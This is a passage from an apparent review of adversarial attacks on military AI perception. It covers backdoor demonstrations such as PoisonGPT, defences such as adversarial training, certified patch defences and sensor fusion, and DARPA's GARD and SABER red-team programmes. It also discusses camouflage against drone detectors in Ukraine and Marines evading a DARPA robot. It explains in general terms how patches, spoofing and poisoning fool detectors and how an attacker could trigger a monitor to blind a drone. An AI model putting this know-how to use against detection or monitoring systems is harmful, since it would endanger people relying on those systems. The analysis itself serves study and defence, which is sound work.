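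Other cases were demonstrations. In PoisonGPT, researchers published a tampered language model under a name similar to a genuine one. The security company Wiz broke into AI services run by SAP and Hugging Face and reached customers' private files, including private models at Hugging Face. An attacker with the same access could have altered them.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that military models are free of backdoors. TrojAI's tools produce false alarms and miss some backdoors, and outsiders cannot scan secret models because they are not in public repositories. If a backdoor made a model miss a launcher, the failure would also look like an ordinary missed detection.

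## Defences and the programmes that test them

Researchers publish defences much faster than anyone tests them under realistic conditions. In *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a 2024 review from the Dutch institute TNO, Brink, van Stijn and colleagues counted 24 papers on adversarial machine learning in the cyber domain from 2014 and 5,415 from 2023. They complain that many papers present small changes to existing methods as breakthroughs. They tested none of the defences. They consider a perfect defence impossible and say defenders should instead make attacks require so many resources that the expected opponent gives up. That is a sensible aim for an army too, provided it also considers the burden each defence imposes.

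### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, the model learns from images that an attack has already altered. In symbols, the training program solves

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

where θ stands for the model's weights and E for the average over the training images. The inner part is the attacker's problem, to find the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training. The program takes a batch of images, searches for a harmful change to each, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and starts again. It has to repeat the search because the old changes no longer fit the new weights. If each search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computing. The finished model runs as fast as before, so this cost falls on the training centre and not on the drone.

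The loss of accuracy is harder to avoid, as the earlier toy classifier shows. The harm from a small change to every pixel grows with the combined size of the weights. Training can limit this harm by shrinking the weights, starting with those on pixels that carry only a little information about the class. But those pixels help to classify unaltered images. A hardened detector therefore ignores faint evidence, which may be all that is available for a distant vehicle.

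Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, tried a simple form of adversarial training on a boat detector. They added 197 adversarial patches to its training images, about a tenth of the total. This reduced the detector's error under a patch attack by about a fifth and slightly lowered its accuracy on real boats.

Brink and colleagues see the choice of training attacks as the main weakness of adversarial training, since nobody can list the attacks that will be used against a model. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study of testing for the US Air Force, found that defences trained on known attacks do not work against new ones. Peng's radar networks, for example, became more vulnerable to a pixel attack after training against added reflectors. The National Academies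 also warn that too much adversarial training could let an enemy with limited access work out which attacks the model was trained on and choose a different one.

### Cleaning and checking the input

Software can also try to remove an attack from the image before the detector runs. One method, feature squeezing, reduces the number of colours and smooths differences between neighbouring pixels. Smoothing works best when an attack brightens one pixel and darkens the next, because the two changes cancel. An attacker who knows about the filter can make broad, smooth changes instead, like those that survived the median filter in Peng's radar experiments.

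Walter and colleagues tested JPEG compression, which shrinks an image file by discarding fine detail, as a defence. It cut the error caused by altered pixels by 61 percent, while adding random noise had almost no effect. But the results of compression varied widely from image to image. Compression can also erase a distant boat or buoy, which occupies only a few pixels, and Walter's team considers that a bigger problem than the attacks. The team cites earlier research that produced adversarial images designed to survive JPEG compression, but did not test the defence against such images.

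Feature squeezing can detect attacks as well as weaken them. The software runs the model on both the original and the squeezed image and raises an alarm if the outputs differ. This roughly doubles the computing for each frame. At Karlskoga, it would have delayed each result by another 30 milliseconds, or 60 centimetres of flight.

The response to an alarm also matters. Brink and colleagues describe a monitor that shuts a model down when the model's loss is abnormal. That may be acceptable for a web service, but on a reconnaissance drone, an enemy who learned to trigger the alarm could blind the aircraft without deceiving its detector.

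Other defences hide the gradient, the calculation that tells an attacker which way to change each pixel. They looked strong at first because standard white-box attacks rely on the gradient. Attackers then got around its absence, or computed their attacks on a surrogate model that did not hide it. Brink's team describes a similar failure with defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the probabilities it assigned to each class. Its inventors reported high robustness against the attacks then in use, but Carlini and Wagner broke it in 2017 with a stronger one.

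Some recent evidence is weaker still. In *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026) propose a detector for attacks on robot vision. They report experiments with only one simple attack, and their validation accuracy jumps between 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, which suggests they tested on only about three images. They did not try an adaptive attack, although they note that such attacks have beaten many earlier detectors.

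### Masking patches and proving limits

Cleaning does little against a printed patch, because the patch's pattern is large and strong enough to survive it. Patch defences therefore look for a region that seems out of place, or that has too much influence on the model's output, and cover it before detection. An adaptive attacker can make the patch blend in, as Wise and Plested did with their aircraft patches, though this weakens the attack somewhat. The software may also do harm by covering a real feature that is small and distinctive, such as a turret or a red cross.

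A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can change the answer, so it does not need to find the patch. The toy classifier illustrates this for faint changes. Its score is 0.8 and its weight vector has a length of about 3.2, so no change shorter than 0.8 / 3.2 = 0.25 can bring the score to zero. The attack that altered every pixel by 0.01 could succeed because its length was 0.32, which is above that limit.

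Deep networks need extra constraints during training to keep their outputs from reacting too strongly to small changes in the input. Brink and colleagues consider one such design, the Parseval network, among the most promising, though it takes a lot of computation. Such constraints give no protection from a patch, because their effect is proven only for changes up to a small limit. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, turning ten pixels from black to white is a change of length 3.2, far outside that limit.

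Patches need a different proof, which can rest on a vote. Suppose an image is 224 pixels wide, and the software shows a classifier only a vertical strip 19 pixels wide, at each of 224 positions in turn. A patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most

32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips

The patch can therefore switch at most 50 votes from the correct class to another, which reduces the lead by 100. If the correct class leads by more than 100 votes, no patch of that width can change the result, whatever its pattern or position. Even an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works, has to break its assumptions, for example by using a larger patch or a second one.

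The proof is slow to compute. Running Karlskoga's detector 224 times, one strip after another, would take 6.7 seconds, in which time the drone would cover about 134 metres. Accuracy also falls, because each strip shows little of the vehicle. The National Academies list restrictive conditions, worse performance and heavy computing as drawbacks of certified methods generally. They see progress in work by Salman and colleagues, who made certified patch defences faster and more accurate by using vision transformers, networks that process an image in separate pieces and can skip the blank ones. That work was on classifiers, however, and a military detector must also find the vehicle and draw a box around it.

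### Several models, several sensors

In an ensemble, several models process the same image and vote, so an attacker needs a pattern that fools most of them. The drone has to run every model, however, and three like the one at Karlskoga, run in turn, would take 90 milliseconds per frame. Voting helps only if the models make different mistakes, and models trained on similar pictures often make the same ones. Training each model on its own share of the data makes the models more different but also weaker, as RAND found with its three small networks.

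Sensor fusion makes it more likely that detectors will make different mistakes, because they work from different evidence. Walter and colleagues at the University of Plymouth tested it with camera, radar and Automatic Identification System (AIS) data from an uncrewed boat on England's south coast. Ships use AIS to broadcast their identity, position and size. Three small detectors, of the same YOLOv8 Nano type that flew at Karlskoga, processed the camera picture, the radar display and a chart of AIS reports.

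The software then checks whether another sensor also shows each detected vessel, whether the positions agree, and whether the size in the AIS report fits the radar echo. Each check raises or lowers the detector's confidence by a fixed amount, and the result stays between 0 and 1. If that amount is 0.3, a false boat that starts at 0.7 and fails all three checks ends at 0.

The table gives the mean squared error, which is 0 when the system is rightly certain and 1 when it is completely wrong.

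| Test | No defence | Fusion | Best other defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17 | 0.12 | – |
| Altered pixels in the radar and AIS pictures | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 (JPEG compression) |
| Patch in the camera picture | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 (adversarial training) |
| One spoofed AIS or radar contact | 0.51 | 0.00 | – |
| Three spoofed contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 | – |
| Five spoofed contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 | – |

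Walter's team advertises reductions of up to 100 percent, but for spoofing that figure applies only to a single false contact. With three, the reduction was 20 percent, and the median confidence in the false contacts was still 0.77. The error rose sharply between one contact and three, although the team argues that more contacts help the system by giving it more to compare. Several false contacts may include an AIS report and a radar echo close enough to support each other, which cannot happen with only one.

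All the attacks added fake boats, and the quantitative tests included no attempt to hide a real one. This is a serious gap for military use, because a rule that discounts anything only one sensor detects will also discount a real boat with its AIS switched off and a weak radar echo, which is how a raiding party might arrive. Even without an attack, the fusion system's errors were smaller on average than the plain detectors' but varied more. It may have been scoring some real boats too low.

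The attacks were also not adaptive, because the search for harmful pixels maximised the detectors' confidence without accounting for the three checks that followed. Fusion nearly tripled the average processing time, from 0.10 to 0.28 seconds, on a laptop with a graphics processor. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would travel 5.6 metres between results instead of 2. The team had not yet optimised its code, so a faster version is plausible.

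### When the sensors fail together

Sensor fusion protects a system only to the extent that its sensors fail for different reasons. Suppose an ordinary camera and a thermal camera each miss 10 percent of vehicles. If their misses are independent, both cameras will miss the same 1 percent of vehicles. But if half of each camera's misses are vehicles that thick fog hides from both, that shared figure rises to at least 5 percent. An attacker can also cause shared misses on purpose, for example with the patches designed to work against both visible and infrared cameras.

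Software can also create a shared weakness among sensors that record separate evidence. The Plymouth system merges the camera view, radar display and AIS chart into one picture before its three detectors run, so an intruder who could edit that picture would alter the input to all three. The pixel attack altered the radar and AIS parts together, and fusion removed only about a third of the error in that case.

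Trusting one sensor by default creates another weakness. Suppose the software adds 0.8 times the lidar's confidence to 0.2 times the camera's, and accepts an object if the total exceeds 0.5. An attacker who makes the object vanish from the lidar succeeds, because even full confidence from the camera adds only 0.2. This is why the lidar attacks on cars that *SoK* reviews work best when the car relies mainly on lidar. Equal weights are not always better, since cameras are unreliable at night. The weights need to change with the conditions, and the attacker must not be able to control when they change.

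RAND recommends keeping a continuous record of each object, which helps with brief failures but cannot recover an object that every sensor missed from the start.

### GARD and its test platform

According to DARPA's *GARD*, the 2019 GARD programme was meant to move the field from defences that each stop one attack to defences against broad classes of attack. Researchers were also to build a theory of why models are vulnerable and find properties that make them more robust. The programme would measure the defences in realistic scenarios instead of with a single simple score.

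The Armory test platform makes results easier to compare. Users specify the dataset, model, attack, defence and scoring method in a configuration file, and the software runs the combination. Another team can then repeat the test with one item changed. This matters because a difference in attack strength alone can lead two papers to report very different success rates. Armory doesn't guarantee a hard test, however, since somebody still has to choose an attack that suits the defence.

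GARD researchers also released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a set of attack and defence programs; APRICOT, MITRE's collection of photographs of printed patches; and training material from Google with sample defences as "test dummies". These releases are mostly for testing defences. They include no general theory and no defence shown to work against broad classes of attack.

In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office in charge of GARD, said in March 2024 that the programme had built state-of-the-art defences against patches and noise. He said some of the tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which could adapt them for the armed forces. Turek gave no figures for how well they work, and the article does not identify a military system that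 uses them. The Pentagon requested 10 million dollars for GARD for 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the project was ending.

### SABER's red team

DARPA's next programme in this area focused on how much damage attacks would do rather than on defence. In its March 2025 call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, DARPA sought tools for a red team, a group authorised to attack its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. It criticised earlier experiments for assuming that attackers had full access to a model's weights and perfect control over its input.

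SABER's red team will get no passwords, weights or hidden access in advance. It may print patches, hack computers, interfere with sensors or combine these methods. According to DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the experiments will cover four levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", the most restricted. Attacking the same vehicle at each level would be a far more direct test of how much secrecy protects it than RAND's test on tiny photographs.

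The programme consists of two exercises, each lasting nine months. In the first, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle driving to a destination. The vehicle will probably carry ordinary and thermal cameras, lidar, radar and GPS. In the second, the team tries to make a small helicopter-type drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The drone will probably have only ordinary and thermal cameras. Each exercise includes four experiments of about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. The first experiment uses only existing tools, to provide a baseline.

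The red team has to consider several sensors at once, which will test the claim that sensor fusion stops most attacks. It is allowed to steal a model's weights or corrupt sensor data, but not to take over the steering directly. This rule isolates the risk from AI, but it also means that the exercises will not show whether jamming the vehicle or putting a tree across the road would work better than attacking its AI.

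Bastian (2025), the programme's manager, presented a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, on scales from 0 to 1, and the three θ weights add up to 1. Suppose the weights are equal and an attack cuts a vehicle's average speed from 10 to 6 kilometres an hour, making P 0.6. If T is 0.5 and C is 0.4, R is 2. If the team learns to prepare the same attack faster and T falls to 0.2, R rises to 2.5, even though the attack slows the vehicle no further.

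The programme's target for the third experiment is a rise of 20 percent over the baseline, so the team could meet it without causing more harm. Anyone judging the vehicle's safety should look at P on its own. The slides are also inconsistent about the drone. One table puts the rate of failed missions in the numerator of P, which would lower the red team's score when an attack succeeds.

DARPA told bidders that SABER "is not interested in defense", though the red team will share what it learns with the vehicles' developers. The two sides will not respond to each other during the experiments. SABER may show how attacks improve over nine months, but it isn't designed to show how quickly a defender could counter them. Its results will take into account a human supervisor's decisions, a factor most published robot experiments left out.

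Contracts followed in 2026. BidPulsar, a site that republishes procurement notices, lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin, dated 1 February. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems the same month. In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to lead work on physical attacks and take part in field tests. DARPA is paying for attacks and ways to measure them, although Kitware and the magazine both describe the work partly as protection.

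No results from the exercises were public by early December 2026, partly because of the timetable. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of planning before the first exercise. If the two-year period started in February 2026, the ground exercise would run from about June 2026 to February 2027, and the drone exercise would follow until late 2027. Even then, outsiders may learn little, because participants need secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication.

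Ground vehicles like SABER's may enter service before the programme has results. In a question to DARPA, a bidder identified SABER's vehicle as one from RACER, a DARPA programme for off-road driving, and DARPA did not correct this. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that four RACER vehicles hunted simulated enemies at Fort Knox in October 2026, and that testers considered them ready for use. The article mentions no attempt to mislead their sensors.

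### Testing rules and the limits of a unit in the field

The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon's director of operational testing to evaluate the autonomous weapons that the office oversees under "realistic operational conditions, including potential adversary action", as quoted by the National Academies. The directive does not list the attacks to try or set a maximum success rate for them. Similarly, the 2023 guidelines from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cited by Walter and colleagues, stress building in security from the design stage but are advisory and do not set a pass mark.

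A National Academies committee doubts that existing tests could fill the gap. Air Force testers check whether a system meets its stated requirements, so they notice an attack only if it lowers performance below the required level. They also cannot try every backdoor trigger. The committee proposes that they instead use a simulated backdoor to make a model fail and check whether a separate monitor detects the failure. It also found that researchers know little about how attacks affect people and AI working together, so the human reviewer at the end of the process is largely untested.

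The committee considers attacks that need unrestricted access to a model unlikely to be practical against a properly protected Air Force system, a finding more reassuring than its own evidence supports. In the same chapter, it warns that an attack built on an accessible model may transfer to a protected one, and that an enemy can use camouflage without breaking into any network. The committee's main remedy is "zero trust" security, which makes every user and program prove its identity before it gets access to data. This would hinder an insider or a hacker, but not an enemy who paints a roof as camouflage, because that requires no access to the data.

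A unit in the field also has fewer defences to choose from than a laboratory. SABER's bidders could expect a drone with a graphics processor and small models, which leaves little computing power for a vote among 224 strips or even three detectors. The mission determines which side effects a commander can accept. The National Academies note that a targeting system may need few false alarms even if it misses some objects, while a surveillance system may need to miss as little as possible. A defence that suppresses doubtful detections could therefore suit a targeting system but cause a surveillance system to miss too many objects.

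Combat data are also scarce. The National Academies give the example of a model trained without pictures taken below freezing, which will be inaccurate in such weather. An army can photograph its own vehicles in snow, but it may have few pictures of the enemy's vehicles, and fewer still of them under a new adversarial pattern. Defenders who retrain on simulated patterns have to guess which patterns the enemy will use.

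Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports that earlier autonomous vehicles often needed weeks of retraining for new terrain, while RACER's software can adapt a model in about a day. But Directive 3000.09 calls for renewed testing after a weapon system changes, and faster retraining helps little if approval takes a month. Skipping the tests would be risky, because the enemy may have staged some of the images collected at the front. The National Academies describe the same conflict in network design, where keeping training data separate from operational networks makes poisoning harder but prevents near-immediate updates when conditions change.

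The committee suggests saving time by holding back "battle reserve" models, much like the spares that RAND considered. If an air force had tested a reserve model in peacetime, crews could install it within hours of an attack on the first model. The reserve would have to differ enough from the first model that the same attack did not transfer to it, and testers would need to check that before a war.

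## Reports from the battlefield and from exercises

Soldiers in Ukraine are already altering how their equipment looks to drones, without waiting for test results. Most public accounts rely on photographs, interviews and social media posts, which can show that soldiers are trying something but seldom whether it worked or why. When a drone flies past a truck without recognising it, there is no strike video to publish.

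The purpose of a change in appearance also matters. Someone may have tuned it against a model, as researchers do with adversarial patches, or designed it with human observers in mind. It may also simply be unfamiliar to the model. Analysts can rarely tell which from a photograph alone.

### Stripes on Russian trucks

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks in bold black-and-white patterns began to appear on Telegram. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks and at least two designs, zebra stripes and swirling leaf shapes. The paint covered most of each vehicle, including the wheels and tyres. The name "dazzle" comes from the First World War, when the artist Norman Wilkinson devised ship patterns that made it harder for submarine crews to judge a vessel's course and speed.

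Ukraine has used the Hornet, a cheap American fixed-wing attack drone made of polystyrene, against Russian supply roads far behind the front. Kyiv Post's *Kyiv's Hornet Drones Attack Key Russian Supply Road Deep Behind Lines* describes dozens of trucks, fuel tankers and military vehicles destroyed on the highways to Crimea. An officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov told Altman (2026, *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*) that units had modified such drones to reach targets up to 250 kilometres away. The software can recognise a type of vehicle and guide the final approach. The officer said it could also choose and strike a target by itself, but that his corps leaves that decision to the operator.

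Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the pictures in the training data. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy said a detector might have learned to look for forest-green paint, for example, or the "Z" that marks Russian vehicles. He also said developers have to keep military detectors narrow so that a model trained on army buses does not pick out school buses. A narrow detector is safer to use on roads shared with civilians, but repainting a vehicle may be enough to evade it.

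Earlier experiments give this argument some support. In Woo and Lee's on-screen test, even a random pattern on a car's roof made the detector much less accurate, but a random patch had no effect on RAND's Humvee model. A painted truck also keeps its outline and shadow, so the paint's effect depends largely on how heavily the drone's detector relies on colour and texture.

None of the reports mentions anyone using a model to choose the stripes, and Newdick considers the paint an improvised response. Russia could have tested patterns on the software in a wrecked Hornet if its engineers were able to read it. It seems to have captured Hornets, since the Azov officer spoke openly about them but would not name certain other drones because Russia had not yet captured one. Without evidence of such tests, the stripes are best described as unfamiliar to the detector rather than optimised against it.

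### Operators and thermal cameras

The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, quoted in SOFX's *Russia Revives WWI-Era Dazzle Camouflage on KamAZ Trucks*, expects the dazzle paint to have little effect once a truck is in a drone operator's sights. Newdick points out that a striped truck is much easier for a person to see than a green one. He presumes the paint is meant to prevent detection while the drone searches by itself, before an operator becomes involved.

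The operator's value therefore depends on what he or she sees. Suppose the detector flags 80 percent of green trucks but only 40 percent of striped ones. An operator who watches the whole video might spot half of the green trucks the detector missed and 80 percent of the striped trucks it missed, because the stripes stand out. Together, the operator and detector would find 90 percent of the green trucks and 88 percent of the striped ones, so the paint would achieve almost nothing even though it halved the detector's success rate. An operator who looks only at what the software flags would find 80 percent of the green trucks and 40 percent of the striped ones.

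Reports differ on which arrangement is more common. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's Radionavigation Lab at UT Austin, reports that remote human operators still fly battlefield drones. The Azov officer, however, said that AI lets his corps launch several drones at once. An operator who supervises more drones can watch less of each one's video, so the paint could matter more.

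Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that dazzle paint does not change what a vehicle looks like in infrared (*Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, republished by Modern Ghana, 2026). She is probably right about a truck at night, when a warm engine stands out and the paint has no sunlight to absorb. On a sunny day, however, the stripes might show up in a thermal image, as the colours on Long and colleagues' boards did, which could make the truck either easier or harder to find.

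According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, some Ukrainian analysts dismiss the paint, arguing that naval dazzle was designed to deceive optical rangefinders and worked only for large ships at long distances, while recognition software works on entirely different principles. This is a good reason not to infer anything from the success of naval dazzle, but it does not address Humphreys's argument, which is about training data and would apply equally to other patterns, such as pink spots.

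### Repainting and retraining

Brave1, the Ukrainian government's military technology initiative, did not say whether the paint works. Its spokesman told RFE/RL that Russia was constantly testing new camouflage and Ukraine was constantly adapting. By July he was saying that Ukraine adapted faster, according to Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish version of an Economist article. It also reports dazzle patterns on some Russian drones, presumably to confuse Ukrainian interceptors.

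Humphreys expects any one design to work only briefly. Developers would retrain the detector on thousands of images of striped trucks, the Russians would change the pattern, and the cycle would start again. Collecting those images is harder than it sounds because the detector needs different trucks in different light. A camera recording 30 frames a second takes a thousand pictures of one truck in about 33 seconds, but they are nearly all alike.

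Newdick suggests that retrained drones could also use the stripes to find Russian targets, because the pattern is unlike anything else on the battlefield. Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Such training would also give Russia a very cheap decoy, because stripes on any old lorry would then attract drones.

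Combatants' verdicts are of limited use. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, promised on 3 June to "hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as", as quoted in United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He spoke days after the first photographs appeared and gave no figures. The Azov officer told Altman that Russia had no effective countermeasure yet, but the measures he listed were nets and men with shotguns posted every 50 metres, not paint. A Russian military blogger also doubted that the patterns would affect modern algorithms. Both he and Kolesnyk were guessing, but the blogger's doubt is a little more persuasive because it goes against his own side's interest.

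None of these accounts from June and July 2026 gives a hit rate for painted trucks. The closest figure is from the monitoring group Tochnyi, which geolocated 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, according to the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg, citing the Telegraph. That count does not separate painted from unpainted trucks, and most of the month had passed before the first reports of stripes. Comparing May with later months would not isolate the effect of the paint either, because mid-range strikes had quadrupled between February and May as the campaign grew, and Russia was putting up nets and posting gunmen at about the same time as it painted the trucks.

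### Tyres on bombers and bombers on tarmac

Russia had tried something similar with aircraft three years earlier. Satellite images from August 2023 showed a Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres on its wings and fuselage. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested that the tyres broke up the aircraft's infrared signature to confuse cruise missiles that use image matching, but noted that nobody knew how well this worked. Other observers thought the tyres might give some physical protection against drones.

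The timing fits that explanation. Ukraine had received Storm Shadow missiles, which find their targets with an infrared camera, and was starting to use a land-attack version of its own Neptune missile with a similar seeker. Such a seeker compares its camera images with stored images of the target, which it can do by measuring how well two pictures line up, without a trained neural network. The tyres may therefore be a countermeasure to an older kind of software, in which case they are not an example of adversarial machine learning.

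Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, brought up the tyres on 13 September 2024 at an event recorded in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). She said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presents this as confirmation of Russia's purpose, but her quoted words support a narrower claim about computer vision models. She called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" of a problem with models and did not cite a missile that had missed or a test result.

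Moore's main concern was the speed of the response. She wanted users in the field to be able to label new images and have a model retrained on them. She argued that if a fix takes six months, the enemy can replace the tyres with something else the day after it arrives.

Like the stripes, the tyres seem to be merely unfamiliar. They were probably not meant to fool people, since an analyst looking at a sharp satellite picture can see a bomber covered in tyres. Later attacks on the bombers do not show whether the tyres work. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine struck four air bases with small drones smuggled into Russia in trucks, an operation described in CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. If a person steered the drone that hit a bomber, the hit would be little evidence of how tyres affect image matching. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires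 On Wings?* calls the tactic's effectiveness "anyone's guess".

Russia has also painted the outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, and the outline of a submarine, with a fake tower, at a naval base. These outlines imitate real targets rather than disguising them, as the tyres do. The War Zone infers that the outlines are meant to draw missiles away from real targets, but does not describe a missile hitting an outline.

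The War Zone reports that Ukraine has used physical decoys more than Russia has. But when a missile hits a dummy launcher, the dummy may have deceived an analyst, the software or both. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough, because modern algorithms would quickly discount it. He wanted decoys that also imitate an aircraft's signature and the daily activity around it. Satellite images taken over a week could reveal that nobody refuels an inflatable jet, even if it looks real in a single image.

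### Eight Marines and a DARPA robot

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes a test with a clearer outcome in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. The system came from Squad X, a DARPA programme to make infantry squads more aware of their surroundings. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* says that its software was designed to identify people. Engineers spent six days training it with a group of Marines, then placed the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged the Marines to touch it without being detected.

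Phil Root, a deputy director at DARPA, told Scharre that the robot had detected none of the eight Marines, according to PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023). Business Insider reports that two of them somersaulted for 300 metres, two approached under a cardboard box, giggling, and another walked up holding branches from a fir tree.

This is better evidence than the photographs of trucks because the testers knew where every Marine was and whether the robot had detected them. But the test was small, with at most six separate attempts, since four of the Marines worked in pairs. A robot that detected 46 percent of such approaches would still miss all six about one time in 40. The result would also be more informative if it could be compared with how often the robot detected Marines who simply walked up to it.

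WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) presents the episode as an example of how brittle AI can be. The somersaults fit that description best, since the Marines' bodies were visible but moved in a way that was presumably absent from the software's training data. The box, by contrast, hid most of the person. A sentry would have been suspicious because boxes do not normally cross a road, but noticing that is a different skill from identifying people in an image. The Marines had spent a week around the robot and were trying to fool it, but nobody reports that they used its model to calculate a disguise.

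### Failures without an opponent

Distribution shift without an attacker makes battlefield reports harder to interpret. Examples are the fog and snow at Karlskoga and the desert Jeep that RAND's satellite model mistook for a building. If that Jeep had been painted with stripes, an observer could easily have attributed the error to the paint. Suppose a drone's detector misses 50 of 100 striped trucks on foggy mornings, but also misses 45 of 100 green trucks in the same fog. The stripes may then account for only about five of the 50 misses.

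### Records that would settle the question

To find out whether the stripes work, an investigator would need the video and the detector's output from every pass over a truck, including passes when the detector found nothing. Someone would have to watch the video to find the trucks the detector missed. The investigator would also need to know the distance, the weather, the software version and whether the operator or the software noticed each truck first. A Hornet destroys itself when it strikes, so only the data it transmits beforehand survives.

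The investigator could then compare striped and green trucks on the same roads in the same weeks. If the detector really finds 80 percent of green trucks and 60 percent of striped ones, the investigator would need about 80 passes over each kind to have a good chance of confirming the difference. Thousands of frames from a single pass would count as one observation.

Explaining why the stripes worked would take a further experiment. Ukraine could paint a captured KAMAZ with the Russian pattern, then with several arbitrary patterns of equal contrast, and fly the same drone over it each time. If all the patterns hid the truck equally well, unfamiliarity would be enough to explain the effect. If the Russian pattern did much better, someone probably tuned it against a detection model. Ukraine has little reason to publish such results, since Russia could use them to decide which patterns to keep.

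## What the surveys and policy studies conclude

Surveys can cover only published results, so they are better evidence of what researchers have studied than of how dangerous the attacks are.

### Four counts of the literature

The most transparent of the recent surveys is *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri. They searched five databases for work published up to May 2025, found 1,041 records and kept 237 papers, classing 115 as mainly about defences and 68 as mainly about attacks. Radanliev, Santos and Maple ran a similar search for their review of attacks on AI agents, *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*. Li and colleagues collected papers on robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Galán, Carrasco and LaTorre (2022) counted papers on military machine learning of any kind in *Military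 Applications of Machine Learning*.

| Survey | How it chose papers | Papers | Attacks covered | Physical tests | Treatment of defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez Pellicer and colleagues | Keyword search of five databases, then screening | 237 | Evasion, poisoning, backdoors and extraction | No count | Scores 30 methods |
| Li and colleagues | "Clear embodied relevance" | Over 500 | The same, plus sensor spoofing, prompts that bypass safety rules, and false memories | 14 of 29 listed attacks on vision labelled physical | Reviews them beside the attacks |
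| Radanliev and colleagues | Keyword search of five databases, Google Scholar and preprints | 78 | Evasion and poisoning, in digital and physical form | One of the categories it recorded | Finds that no single defence is enough |
| Galán and colleagues | One search of the Web of Science database | 525 | "Adversarial example" is one small theme | Not assessed | Not assessed |

"Physical" in Li's table describes what the attacker would change, and the test itself may have been simulated. Four of the 14 physical attacks list only a driving simulator or a game engine as their source of data, and another four list real-world data. The column names datasets, not test conditions, so the ten attacks that don't list real-world data may still have been tested outdoors. The table is clearer about the attacker's knowledge, which was complete in 20 of the 29 attacks.

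Radanliev's team started with 660 records and removed 312 duplicates, which leaves 348, but it reports screening only 300. The missing 48 equal the number of records from Google Scholar and preprint servers, so the team may never have screened those sources, which it had added to catch the newest work. The team's conclusion that no single defence protects every layer of an AI agent is plausible, but it is based on other people's papers. In its own experiments, the team ran two standard attacks on two image classifiers, one of which reads handwritten digits, and neither classifier plans or controls anything.

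Galán's team searched for papers that mention both "machine learning" and any phrase starting with "military". The results included a great deal of research on soldiers' health. Web of Science classified 23 of the 525 papers under remote sensing and 19 under psychiatry. The search would also miss a paper on recognising tanks in radar images if it never used the word "military". The team had no access to military libraries, and they suggest that medical research faces fewer strategic restrictions from governments. The small number of papers on adversarial examples is therefore weak evidence of how much work armies have done on them.

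### How the surveys read the evidence

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues list success rates of up to 90 percent for flat patches and up to 85 percent for patches on solid objects. When a study had several results, they used "the maximum or typical" one, and they listed results from simulated and real conditions in the same column. They mark the 85 percent figure as tested in the real world and cite a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, apparently the one reporting the Australian trial with cars. In that trial's outdoor tests, the roof patch lowered the detector's score by 25 to 80 percent.

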